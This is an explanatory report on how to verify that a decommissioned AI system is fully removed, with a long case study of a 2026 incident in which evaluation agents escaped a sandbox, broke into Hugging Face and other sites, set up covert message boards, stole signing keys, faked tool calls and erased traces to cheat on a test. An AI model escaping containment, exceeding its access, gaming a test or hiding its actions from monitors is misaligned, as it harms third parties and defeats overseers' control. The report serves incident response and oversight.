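# Verifying that a decommissioned AI system has been fully removed

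## What removing an AI system means and what would count as proof

Decommissioning an AI system means taking it permanently out of use. Companies do this when a newer model makes an old one not worth running, regulators sometimes order it, and it becomes part of the security clean-up after an incident such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Someone other than the operator, such as a customer, a court or another government, may then want evidence that the system is gone, meaning that no copy, component or access path remains that would let it run again.

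Such evidence is hard to supply because a copy could be anywhere, and any check covers only some places. An inspector who searches 500 servers and finds no model still doesn't know whether there is a copy on a drive in a desk drawer. Examining the original doesn't help either, since copying a file doesn't change it. The cryptography paper *Proving Erasure* (2019) notes that a remote storage server cannot prove that it didn't secretly keep a backup. Encrypting the data first only postpones the problem. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the key may leak later, or someone may break the encryption.

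The one known exception needs quantum hardware. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) showed that a sender can encode a message in quantum states, which generally cannot be copied. The recipient can measure each state in either of two ways, and measuring it one way destroys the information the other would have revealed. To delete the message, the recipient measures every state in the way that destroys the message and returns the results. The sender then compares them with check values hidden at positions the recipient could not know. Earlier schemes of comparable strength needed more quantum bits per message bit as the required security rose, while the scheme from Chung and colleagues needs only a constant number. These methods cannot verify the deletion of an existing AI model, because it is stored on ordinary disks and chips that anyone with access can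 copy.

The main concern in removing an AI system is its weights, the file of learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run it. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, Barnett (2026) calls the verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem" and argues that a state might be unable to convince other states that it had deleted every copy of a model, even if it had. Ordinary training already puts copies of the weights on many chips, and developers save numerous checkpoints (versions of the weights from some point in training). Even tamper-proof logs of the whole process would not be conclusive proof, because someone might still physically extract the weights from the hardware, and the developer is better placed to do that than any outsider.

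Barnett considers the hardest case, in which rival governments have a model dangerous enough that both would want to keep it. Removal is easier to verify when a company wants its old model gone and the auditor believes its records. In both cases, though, searches that find nothing can't prove full removal, however many are run, because a single surviving copy would make the claim false. An operator can realistically make only a narrower claim about named machines at a stated time, under assumptions that the other side can examine and reject.

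### What there is to remove

Deleting the weights would not be enough even if it were provable, because a working AI system has many other parts. This is especially true of an agent, a model run in a loop with tools so that it can act on computers and not only produce text. A removal may have to cover:

- the weights, with every checkpoint
- derivative models, which someone fine-tuned from those weights or trained on the model's outputs, and which go on working after the parent is gone
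- the serving software that loads the weights and answers requests
- the agent's memory: notes, conversation histories and working files that carry over from one session to the next
- credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to systems) and the accounts they belong to
- scheduled jobs that start the system again at a set time or after a reboot
- backups of any of this
- code or data that the agent left on other machines

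Official guidance has started to reflect this spread. The Australian Government's *Decommission*, part of a technical standard for its agencies, distinguishes decommissioning, which covers the entire production system, from retiring a model. Under the government's *Statement 40*, an agency must first write a plan that identifies which components it will shut down, disable or reuse. An addendum for AI agents, also titled *Decommission*, adds agent memory and the tools, logs and resources unique to each agent.

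Removing one part of an AI system can leave other parts in place. OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, is an ordinary example. According to OpenClaw's *Uninstall* instructions, the removal prompt preselects only the background service, and users must choose separately whether to remove the agent's stored state, its workspace and the desktop app. The service can keep running after the main program is gone, so the instructions include a procedure for that case. Users with several profiles must repeat the deletion for each one, and users who ran the agent remotely must repeat it on the remote host. Machines with a very old installation may still have a service under the product's former name. If the command still works after these steps, a second installation may remain. Removal is this complicated even though OpenClaw's makers want users to be able to remove it and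 its uninstaller returns an error when any part of the job fails.

Those instructions deal with the user's own machines. An agent usually also holds keys to services that other companies run, and IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* advises disabling each key on the provider's platform. Disabling keys may not remove everything, however. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) separates revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which removes its identity and everything that identity entitles it to. An agent whose session has been revoked may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, making it a dormant threat. De-provisioning has to reach the organisation that issued the identity and every organisation that accepted it.

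Backups pose a different problem because making them is good practice. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* recommends that operators of large language models retain secure versions of models, weight files and fine-tuning checkpoints so that they can recover from an attack. Somebody has to find those copies when the system is decommissioned. The guide also asks for an inventory of all AI assets. The quality of that inventory probably matters more than the quality of the deletion tool, because a backup missing from the inventory will remain even if the tool deletes everything listed.

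A still wider definition of removal would cover the altered workflows, lost human skills and skewed records that *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) counts among the things a withdrawn system leaves behind. These can do harm, but they cannot restart a model, so they fall outside removal in the sense used here. Records are a partial exception, because an organisation that files a model's outputs as facts and later trains a new model on those files has made a derivative model, perhaps without noticing.

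### Withdrawn, stopped, locked down, destroyed

Announcements that a system has "shut down" can refer to any of four quite different conditions.

A system is withdrawn when some group of users can no longer reach it. OpenAI's o3 model left ChatGPT on 26 August 2026, but developers could still use it through the company's programming interface as before, according to the release notes listed in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026). It can also be unclear whether a company has stopped using a system internally. Amazon gave up an experimental hiring tool after failing to correct its bias against women, yet Frimpong relays reports that a reduced version stayed in limited use into 2018. No independent auditor examined the tool, so outsiders have little evidence beyond those reports.

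A system is stopped when no machine is running it, but all its files are still there, and restarting it may take only minutes. Software maintenance terms can mislead. *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, defines a "deprecated" agent as one that has a decommissioning date and takes no new integrations, so a deprecated agent may still be running.

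Lock-down means moving the weights to restricted storage and ending their use without destroying them. An operator might choose this to preserve evidence, or to keep the model available for research. It is reversible on purpose, so the relevant questions are who can open the storage and whether anyone would notice. (Keeping records about a system is a separate matter. The Australian Government's *Statement 41* requires agencies to preserve compliance records through retirement, which is sensible, since without them nobody could check the removal afterwards.)

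A system is destroyed when nobody can read its weights any more. The operator can overwrite the storage or physically destroy it. If the weights were encrypted, the operator can instead destroy the key and leave the unreadable data in place. This is called cryptographic erasure, and it works only if no other copy of the key exists.

These conditions apply to individual copies of a model, so one copy can be in a different condition from another. A company can truthfully report that it destroyed its weights even if a stolen copy is still running elsewhere.

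### What each claim needs as evidence

An operator who reports that an AI system has been removed may mean that it is no longer running, that no part of it remains on particular machines, or that it can't be restored. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one can be nearly worthless as evidence for another.

The claim that nothing is running is the easiest to support. The evidence can include lists of active processes, network traffic, power draw and cloud bills. But these cover only the period of observation, and during that period a dormant system looks the same as an absent one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) therefore separates two steps in its response plan for AI catastrophes: containment, which stops a system from acting, and neutralization, which makes sure it cannot resume. If responders lift containment before they finish neutralization,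 the threat may return at nearly its old strength. The catastrophes in the plan are hypothetical, but security teams have long treated containment and eradication (removing everything an intruder left) as different jobs.

To show that nothing is left on these machines, a checker needs complete lists of the machines and the storage inside each one, and a way to examine or overwrite that storage without relying on software that might be compromised. Current rules give little guidance on this last requirement. The Australian Government tells agencies to wipe servers, storage devices and network components and to end cloud services, "ensuring no data remains", but gives no method for doing so. The UK government wants data custodians, the people responsible for the data, to validate deletions. A custodian's signature is decent evidence that somebody followed a procedure, but much weaker evidence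 of what is on the disk.

The claim that nothing can bring the system back covers outside copies, forgotten backups, live credentials and scheduled jobs, both now and in the future. Most people care about this claim most, but it can't be proven because no one can prove that no copy exists. The available evidence is indirect: logs of who had access to the weights, an inventory that records what happened to every item, confirmation from outside services that the keys no longer work, and a long period of observation with no activity. For a very dangerous model, Barnett would add continuing surveillance of the developer and of what its chips are running, but concedes that the weights might have left before the surveillance began. Gruetzemacher thinks that replacing all the network and computing infrastructure would give nearly complete confidence, but that hardly anyone would pay for it. That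 confidence would extend only to the infrastructure that was replaced.

### The layers of a server

The middle claim is hard to prove even for a single server. The obvious check, listing the files on the disk and looking for the weights, relies on several components to report what the disk holds. A program requests the list from the operating system, the operating system requests data from the drive, and a small computer inside the drive returns it. Any of these could return a false result, and the programs above it would have no way to detect it.

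*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft from the US standards institute NIST that became final in May 2018, describes computers as layers. Files and applications are at the top, and the operating system that manages them is below. Both depend on the platform, the draft's term for the hardware together with its firmware. Firmware is software stored in a hardware component. According to NIST, it sits in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off.

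The boot firmware, often called the BIOS, prepares the hardware and then starts the operating system. A compromised version can therefore alter the operating system before any check inside that system begins. Other components, such as storage controllers, network controllers and graphics processors, have their own firmware. According to Regenscheid, a single computer may contain tens or hundreds of microcontrollers with programmable firmware. Beneath the updatable firmware, there is usually some boot code that the manufacturer builds into a chip and that no update can change.

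Servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer on the server's board that lets administrators control the machine remotely. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) describes it as operating separately from the operating system and the firmware, even when the system is shut down, so switching a server off does not necessarily switch off the controller. The NSA (2023), which issued the guidance jointly with CISA, warns that an attacker in the controller can manipulate data on any attached storage and disable security features of the main machine.

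This is why a rebuild, the standard remedy for a compromised machine, has limits. In a rebuild, the administrator replaces the machine's software from a known clean copy. That normally replaces the files and the operating system but leaves the boot firmware, the management controller and the component firmware unchanged. Unwanted software or access that can survive a reboot, a reinstallation or a clean-up is said to have persistence, and these low layers are good places to achieve it. A firmware chip couldn't hold the weights of a large model, but it could hold an implant, which is unauthorised code that lets someone keep control of the machine. That person could then put the model back.

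Checking each layer from the one below has to end at a root of trust, the component that the checker assumes is trustworthy. Fixed boot code is a natural candidate because nobody can rewrite it after manufacture, although this also means nobody can repair a mistake in it. With a root of trust, a machine can produce an attestation, a signed report of the software it has loaded, which someone elsewhere can compare with a list of approved software. A good attestation supports the claim that the machine started with approved software. This is useful but rather limited for verifying removal, because the report doesn't cover a copy of the weights that lies unused on the disk or a copy on another machine.

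### How far the comparison with malware goes

Nearly all practical experience of removing software that might come back is with malware, so most of the evidence about AI removal has to come from there. Malware and AI models are similar in two ways. Both are files that anyone with access can copy without leaving a trace, and both can return through access that the clean-up left open. A team that deletes every malicious program, or every copy of an AI agent, has not finished if it overlooks one working credential.

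The comparison with malware is weaker when it comes to size and hardware. Malware tends to be small and to run on whatever computer it lands on. The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and running them takes a cluster of several specialised processors. A transfer that large has a fair chance of showing up in network records, and far fewer machines could run the model. These differences offer only limited reassurance, because a terabyte fits on one ordinary drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards, so an inspector who watches only the giant data centres would miss most of the places where a copy could run.

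An agent also does not have to carry its weights with it. The part that acts on other people's machines can be a short script that calls a model hosted elsewhere, as small and portable as any malware. Cutting off access to the hosted model disables every copy of the script at once, which malware responders can rarely do, but only until someone points the script at a different model.

The last difference is that a developer told to destroy a valuable model may prefer to keep a copy, whereas the owner of an infected computer wants the malware gone. The developer also controls the machines, backups and logs that an inspector would need to rely on.

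## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: cleaning up after escaped agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. The test, ExploitGym, gives agents software flaws to exploit, and OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. Agents found a route on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, with no person directing them, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, looking for material to help them cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents coordinated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to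 release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the break-in a day later.

Both companies then had to remove what the agents had left behind. OpenAI, which had already tried one clean-up two weeks earlier, also had to deal with the model itself.

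### The first clean-up

The agents got out through a package server running JFrog's Artifactory, which supplied them with software from inside OpenAI's research network so that they didn't have to download it from the internet. Agents had been misusing the server for months. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI dates the first file they wrote there to 20 April and the first message from one agent to the others to 12 May. An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Responders found out how much control the agents had only after the agents' traffic overloaded the server and took it down late on 4 July.

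They found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories (storage areas for packages), plug-ins that could run commands, and altered settings. On 5 July OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server started running at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI also withdrew the login that research workloads had shared, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights and restricted the requests they could make. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. OpenAI's researchers later told a security conference that the company had believed the problem was fixed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again,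 and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

This was a decent clean-up by the usual standards of malware response. The team rebuilt the server instead of repairing it, revoked credentials and told JFrog about the flaw. Nothing in OpenAI's description of the incident suggests that any account, plug-in or file from the old server was carried over to the new one. The rebuilt server would probably have passed an audit on the morning of 6 July.

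Responders had cleaned up a compromised server, but the compromise was only part of the problem. The people leading the response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered. The rebuild wiped it only as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The new board used a different feature of the server, and the new route to the internet used a different flaw.

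Wijk and colleagues explain that agents could post to the message board with only the permissions they needed to install packages, because the package server isn't designed to stop its users from communicating. Revoking administrator rights therefore could not have closed this channel. OpenAI would have had to replace the server with something that isolated agents from each other, or do without it. In late July, it removed the server from that research environment.

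The agents also had the same reason to cheat as before, because OpenAI restarted the evaluation without removing the tasks that its models had never solved. These made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of them may be impossible.

### What the model had learned

Training may also help explain the quick return. OpenAI says the agents that set up the new board ran on a model it had trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. Training changes a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found rare cases of agents using improvised channels to share information, which training had reinforced. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as passing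 data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this probably made using the package server as a message board a more obvious option for the agents.

If that's right, the rebuild restored the server to a clean state, and OpenAI then connected it to a model that had learned the behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary malware cleanup has no close equivalent, because a responder who reinstalls a server doesn't expect its authorised users to have learned the intruder's methods.

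The evidence for this is suggestive, but other explanations also fit. The agents in May built the first board without an earlier one to learn from, so the behaviour can arise without prior exposure. Wijk and colleagues describe the July agents as getting stuck on impossible tasks, searching the package server for a way to cheat and finding traces of other agents. A freshly trained model might have done the same. The new board worked differently from the old one, so the agents can't simply have repeated a memorised recipe, but a general tendency to look for shared places and leave notes there would be enough. OpenAI could test these explanations by taking a version of the model trained without the board and running it in the same rebuilt environment, but it hasn't reported doing so, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

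The explanations call for different remedies. If the conditions caused the return, OpenAI needed to fix the tasks and isolate the agents from one another. If the habit was in the weights, every checkpoint from after mid-May and every derivative model was suspect, and a clean server would not help for long. OpenAI didn't have to determine which explanation was right, because by the end of July it had both changed the environment and withdrawn the model.

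### Keys that outlasted the agents

On 13 July agents took the package server's signing key. The server uses this key to sign the tokens that prove who a user is, so anyone who has it can make a valid administrator token. The agents left key material in a part of the server's storage that anyone on the network could read without logging in. On 19 July agents in a separate evaluation found it and regained administrator access. They ran on a different model, from the same family as Astra, which was then OpenAI's next release. OpenAI observes that because the agents could make new credentials at any time, they "did not need to maintain a persistent implant in the target".

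OpenAI had not yet noticed the theft and nobody had tried to remove anything, so this wasn't a failed clean-up. But if responders had deleted every unauthorised account and malicious program on 18 July and shut down the original model, the key material would still have been there as inert data. No scan for running software would have flagged it, and agents on another model could have used it. Responders also couldn't have revoked the tokens one by one, because tokens that had not yet been made would not have been on any list. The remedy is to replace the signing key, which makes all copies of the old one useless wherever they are.

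Hugging Face had the same difficulty. Agents took a signing key there too and made their own valid tokens, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's findings by the IT company noze.

After regaining access on 19 July, agents got much further into OpenAI's network. They gained administrator control of a research cluster (a group of machines managed as one) and read 956 secrets from the cloud service where OpenAI stored them. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, whose alert had started the investigation a few hours earlier. Any secret that still worked would give agents a way back in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says OpenAI started revoking affected credentials on 19 July. OpenAI's technical report gives exact numbers for the accounts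 and repositories OpenAI removed, but no number for the secrets it replaced.

### The full response

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Agents took the secrets and the cluster in between. OpenAI then did the following:

- In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods (the units in which a cluster runs software) that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts.
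- On the same day they blocked ExploitGym from running at all and cut the research environment's outbound network access. They also blocked access to the package server, which they later took out of the environment completely.
- They reimaged, or rebuilt, the worker machines they knew to be compromised, and started a full rebuild of the cluster, the database and the storage.
- By 23 July staff had reported all workloads on the model's family shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the weights.
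- On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference (the running of a trained model) for the main research model, and did the same for its derivative models.
- On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family.

Responders searched for pods, repositories and accounts that the agents had created, and deleted the ones they found. The resulting counts are precise but include only what responders found, and there are signs that the agents had created more. OpenAI's timeline records that agent-created pods and storage volumes were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, but not who deleted them. If the agents did, the six pods that responders terminated were only the ones that remained.

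The message boards also extended beyond the 311 repositories. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on the package server in the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. But agents exchanged files through outside services and through datasets on Hugging Face, where disabling a repository at OpenAI has no effect. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to set up improvised boards since at least May. OpenAI traced one outside store, an account at a company it calls Organization 1, and arranged to preserve the contents and then remove them. The agents had also broken into an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a relay, so cleaning that machine was not up to OpenAI.

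Rebuilding a machine works better against unknown changes because it replaces everything, so nobody has to list what an intruder did first. On 9 July, for example, the agents had swapped a trusted software image in the package server's cache for one of their own, so any machine that later fetched it would have run their code. OpenAI confirmed the swap and found no evidence that any machine had fetched the image. That finding is only as reliable as the logs behind it, but it matters less because the server is gone and the cluster has been rebuilt.

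However, a rebuild requires a complete list of machines. OpenAI says only that it reimaged "known compromised worker nodes" and removed "known footholds". It also chose to rebuild the whole cluster, with the database and storage, presumably because it doubted that it had found everything. The report of 26 August records the start of the rebuild but gives no completion date. It also doesn't mention firmware, which a rebuild normally leaves unchanged. On rented cloud machines, checking firmware is mostly the cloud provider's responsibility, and OpenAI reports no sign that agents reached it.

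### The checkpoint found on 29 July

The dates for shutting down the model seem inconsistent. If all workloads on the model's family had stopped by 23 July, nothing should have been left to stop on 25 July. The earlier date may cover evaluations and the later one training runs and derivatives, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

Six days after staff reported the whole model family shut down, another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) turned up that OpenAI still had to shut down. OpenAI describes it as "low-traffic", which may be why it took so long to find. Someone who looks for models by their activity will find the busy ones first and could easily miss one that answers an occasional request. A checkpoint with no traffic would be even harder to find this way, and staff would have to look for it in a list of stored files.

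OpenAI was about as well placed to do this as any company could be. It owned the model and wanted it off, it controlled the computers, and its executives were following the response. No reluctant developer was hiding a copy, which is the case that worries Barnett. OpenAI still missed a checkpoint, and by its own account found it only during the second week of a company-wide effort. It hasn't published how it found the checkpoint or what the checkpoint was doing in those six days. The company is now building tools to identify and halt evaluation workloads across the organisation by type of agent or task. This suggests that responders in July had no single place to look, though OpenAI doesn't put it this way.

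### What became of the weights

OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed "available copies" from the places where researchers had kept them, and began rekeying them (encrypting them under new keys). These steps lock down the weights, but the weights still exist and OpenAI can presumably decrypt them. Two other descriptions from late August are consistent with this. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model from research access, and in its blog post of 26 August it wrote of "quarantining" the weights. None of the three descriptions mentions destroying the weights or a date for doing so.

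Rekeying protects against a person or agent who has an old key and later reaches the restricted storage. It does nothing about a copy that someone has already decrypted, or an old encrypted copy held by someone who also has the old key. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that agents copied any weights, but given the 956 secrets, changing the keys was a sensible precaution.

The phrase "available copies" may not cover every copy, such as backups or copies on machines that were offline during the search. The checkpoint of 29 July is a reason to want a full count, but OpenAI has not said how many checkpoints the family had or how many copies it removed, so outsiders have no total to compare the work against.

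There is a fair argument for keeping the weights. They are the main evidence in the case, and only running the model can answer some questions, such as whether its agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In August, however, Wijk and colleagues could not query the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. If that continues, OpenAI will bear the risk of storing the model without learning anything more from it.

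The lock-down also covers only some of the models involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about one in twenty of the agents, stayed on the market. OpenAI argues that customers use it with safeguards that were absent from the evaluation. In a test OpenAI designed after the incident, a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI describes the model whose agents used the leftover keys on 19 July as internal and not intended for release, but its report doesn't make clear whether that model belongs to the locked-down family.

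### Hugging Face: rebuilding when in doubt

Hugging Face did not control the model. It could only remove what the agents had left on its own systems and make sure that whatever they had taken no longer worked. It cut their network access on 13 July, and the last action it recorded was at 14:14 UTC that day.

Three days later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, eradicated their foothold across the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised nodes. The company had also replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing a wider set as a precaution. It advised users to change their own access tokens.

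Defenders struggled to decide which machines were compromised. The agents had scattered code from hacking benchmarks across the infrastructure, and it was hard to tell from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence on a machine. Defenders rebuilt any system they had doubts about, and in many cases the safest option was to tear down whole clusters. These details come from a post-mortem that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published on 27 July with input from Hugging Face, as summarised in Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*.

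When rebuilding a machine is easy, it makes sense to accept many unnecessary rebuilds to avoid mistaking a rootkit for harmless test code and leaving an intruder in place. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists "immutable infrastructure" among the things that worked. Administrators using this approach never modify a running machine but replace it with a new one built from a stored image, so rebuilding is routine. In a comment published by the training organisation SANS, an author of the post-mortem describes an adversary that "fabricates evidence at volume, without meaning to", and concludes that rebuilding is better than trying to reconstruct an attack path that may never have existed. That author admits to being biased, but the reasoning seems sound for anyone whose systems are set up this way. Rebuilding would be much more work for an organisation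 with a few hand-configured servers.

According to noze, the agents had built a self-restarting fleet of programs on eleven nodes, so removing one program at a time might have achieved little. They had also enrolled an outside machine in Hugging Face's private network. A team that worked through a list of the company's own servers would have missed it. To find and remove it, the team would have had to check the network's list of members.

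The agents had gained write access to some of Hugging Face's source code. If they had altered the code or the published images, the rebuilt machines could have included those changes, so the software check was perhaps the most important part of the clean-up. Hugging Face declared its container images and packages "verified clean" and, according to noze, based this on their matching the expected digests. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. A match is strong evidence that nobody has altered the file since someone recorded the digest, provided that the intruder could not also alter the record. It can't reveal a malicious change made to the source code before the image was built.

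noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes), branches or workflow changes in its source code. OpenAI, however, says that on 13 July an agent changed a private Hugging Face repository, proposed the change for inclusion and triggered an automated job that ran the agent's code. It says the proposal was then closed and its branch deleted before anything reached a release. Both accounts can be true if Hugging Face was describing what remained when it looked and OpenAI was describing what had happened. Dubach similarly notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company's assurance that no unauthorised package shipped doesn't mean the agents had no write access. What remains matters most for removal, but the job had run before the branch was deleted, so anything it touched also needed checking.

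### How Hugging Face knew which credentials to replace

Much of Hugging Face's inventory came from the agents' own records. While stopping the intrusion, the company retrieved logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. According to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it was "able to recover" about 17,600 actions and deciphered "most" of the encrypted payloads. Hugging Face published the details on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

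According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that analysts recovered after decoding the agents' traffic. A team that stopped after the ordinary search would have replaced only a quarter of the stolen credentials and had no sign that it had missed any.

Replacing credentials in bulk avoids some of this dependence on good forensics. As with the rebuilds, a company that changes everything an intruder could have reached doesn't need to know exactly what the intruder took. The Cloud Security Alliance lists mass rotation of credentials among the measures that worked. Hugging Face announced its wider rotation on 16 July, well before it published the full reconstruction, and that seems the right order. Bulk replacement disrupts everyone who uses those credentials, and it still requires a list of what the intruder could have reached, though that list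 is easier to draw up than a list of what the intruder took.

### Who checked

OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI's technical report says their job was to validate "key findings" and help identify changes to technology, policies and procedures. The blog post says they were to validate the company's "understanding" of the incident. Neither document says that CrowdStrike confirmed the removal was complete, or specifies which findings it tested or what it concluded. CrowdStrike was among the experts retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement that often keeps the detailed results confidential.

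The other outside review is public. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The researchers sought to determine which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed.

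Removal was not among the seven. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI's investigation process, its planned remediation and the extent of the security compromise were out of scope. The period they examined ended on 13 July, so it left out the return of 19 July and everything OpenAI did in response. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims. A footnote explaining why they couldn't use the model cites OpenAI's statement that it had been deactivated and encrypted. So although METR and Redwood investigated the incident, they did not verify the shutdown.

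Their work still bears on removal because it shows how far anyone can rely on the records. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agent runs, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later search for agents that had used the main message board produced 1,196. Both searches were reasonable, but a team that relied only on the first to list the agents involved would have missed most of them.

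The agents could also tamper with some of the evidence. In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents faked tool calls, so the record shows one command when another had run. All of these fakes were apparently small experiments. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day after agents had gained enough control to edit it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any way that matters, but can't rule it out. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read material that three people could not have read in six days, and they caught the model making mistakes. Anyone auditing the removal would have had to use many of the same logs.

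OpenAI handled the clean-up through its own governance. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews safeguards and makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws in its own product and validate the patches, which provided an outside check on the repairs but not on whether anything remained. Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists but didn't name them. When noze reviewed the technical timeline, it still listed independent forensic confirmation as an open question.

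One outside confirmation came by accident. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. It had identified those two from its own evidence, without knowing what OpenAI held. The exchange led the companies to realise that they might be investigating the same incident.

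## Traces found later: what the first searches missed

OpenAI's July clean-up covered the agents and machines that the company knew about at the time. Over the next ten weeks, outsiders kept finding its agents' activity elsewhere. Anthropic, which began checking its own records because of the July incident, also had to revise its first account. Both cases matter for removal because responders can clean up only the places they know about.

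### OpenAI: more sites in September and October

On 4 September the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that AI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. Agents then added roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, some of which mentioned OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that they used the pages to swap tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Moderators began deleting the pages in June, but agents restored pages and carried on.

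OpenAI replied the next day, acknowledging that it had not disclosed what it now calls the "wiki incident". It promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. Someone at the company may have known about the wiki for a while, since Fortune says the agents stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site.

On 9 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that agents had used at least 12 more sites. One was a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents edited nearly 30 times from May to July. On text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on Iowa cancer statistics. They also took access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to fetch public crime data from an FBI site. One user's key ended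 up in a public log on Vanderbilt University's website. Deleting the agents' messages would not disable that key, which stays usable until somebody replaces it.

In late September, Australia's government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to non-public government information, as Kovacs reported in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (2026). The system belonged to Medicare, the national health programme, according to Smalley's *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (2026). OpenAI had learned of the access in mid-August but did not apologise until 28 September, after the prime minister had told reporters about it. Its technical report of 26 August covers only the Hugging Face incident and omits the Australian one.

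On 1 October Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up, reported that agents had targeted the websites of 55 organisations, including the Mayo Clinic and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Its investigators, who used only public records, covered the period from March to 20 September and found that most of the data the agents collected was public. No outside expert had confirmed their findings when Smalley wrote. The investigators said the agents had erased some traces of their activity, so public records can't show whether the agents reached anything sensitive. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investigating and that much of the activity involved "routine research tasks".

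By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It was still searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and had said the work could take months, as IANS reported in *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). OpenAI said Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found.

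### What belongs to the July incident

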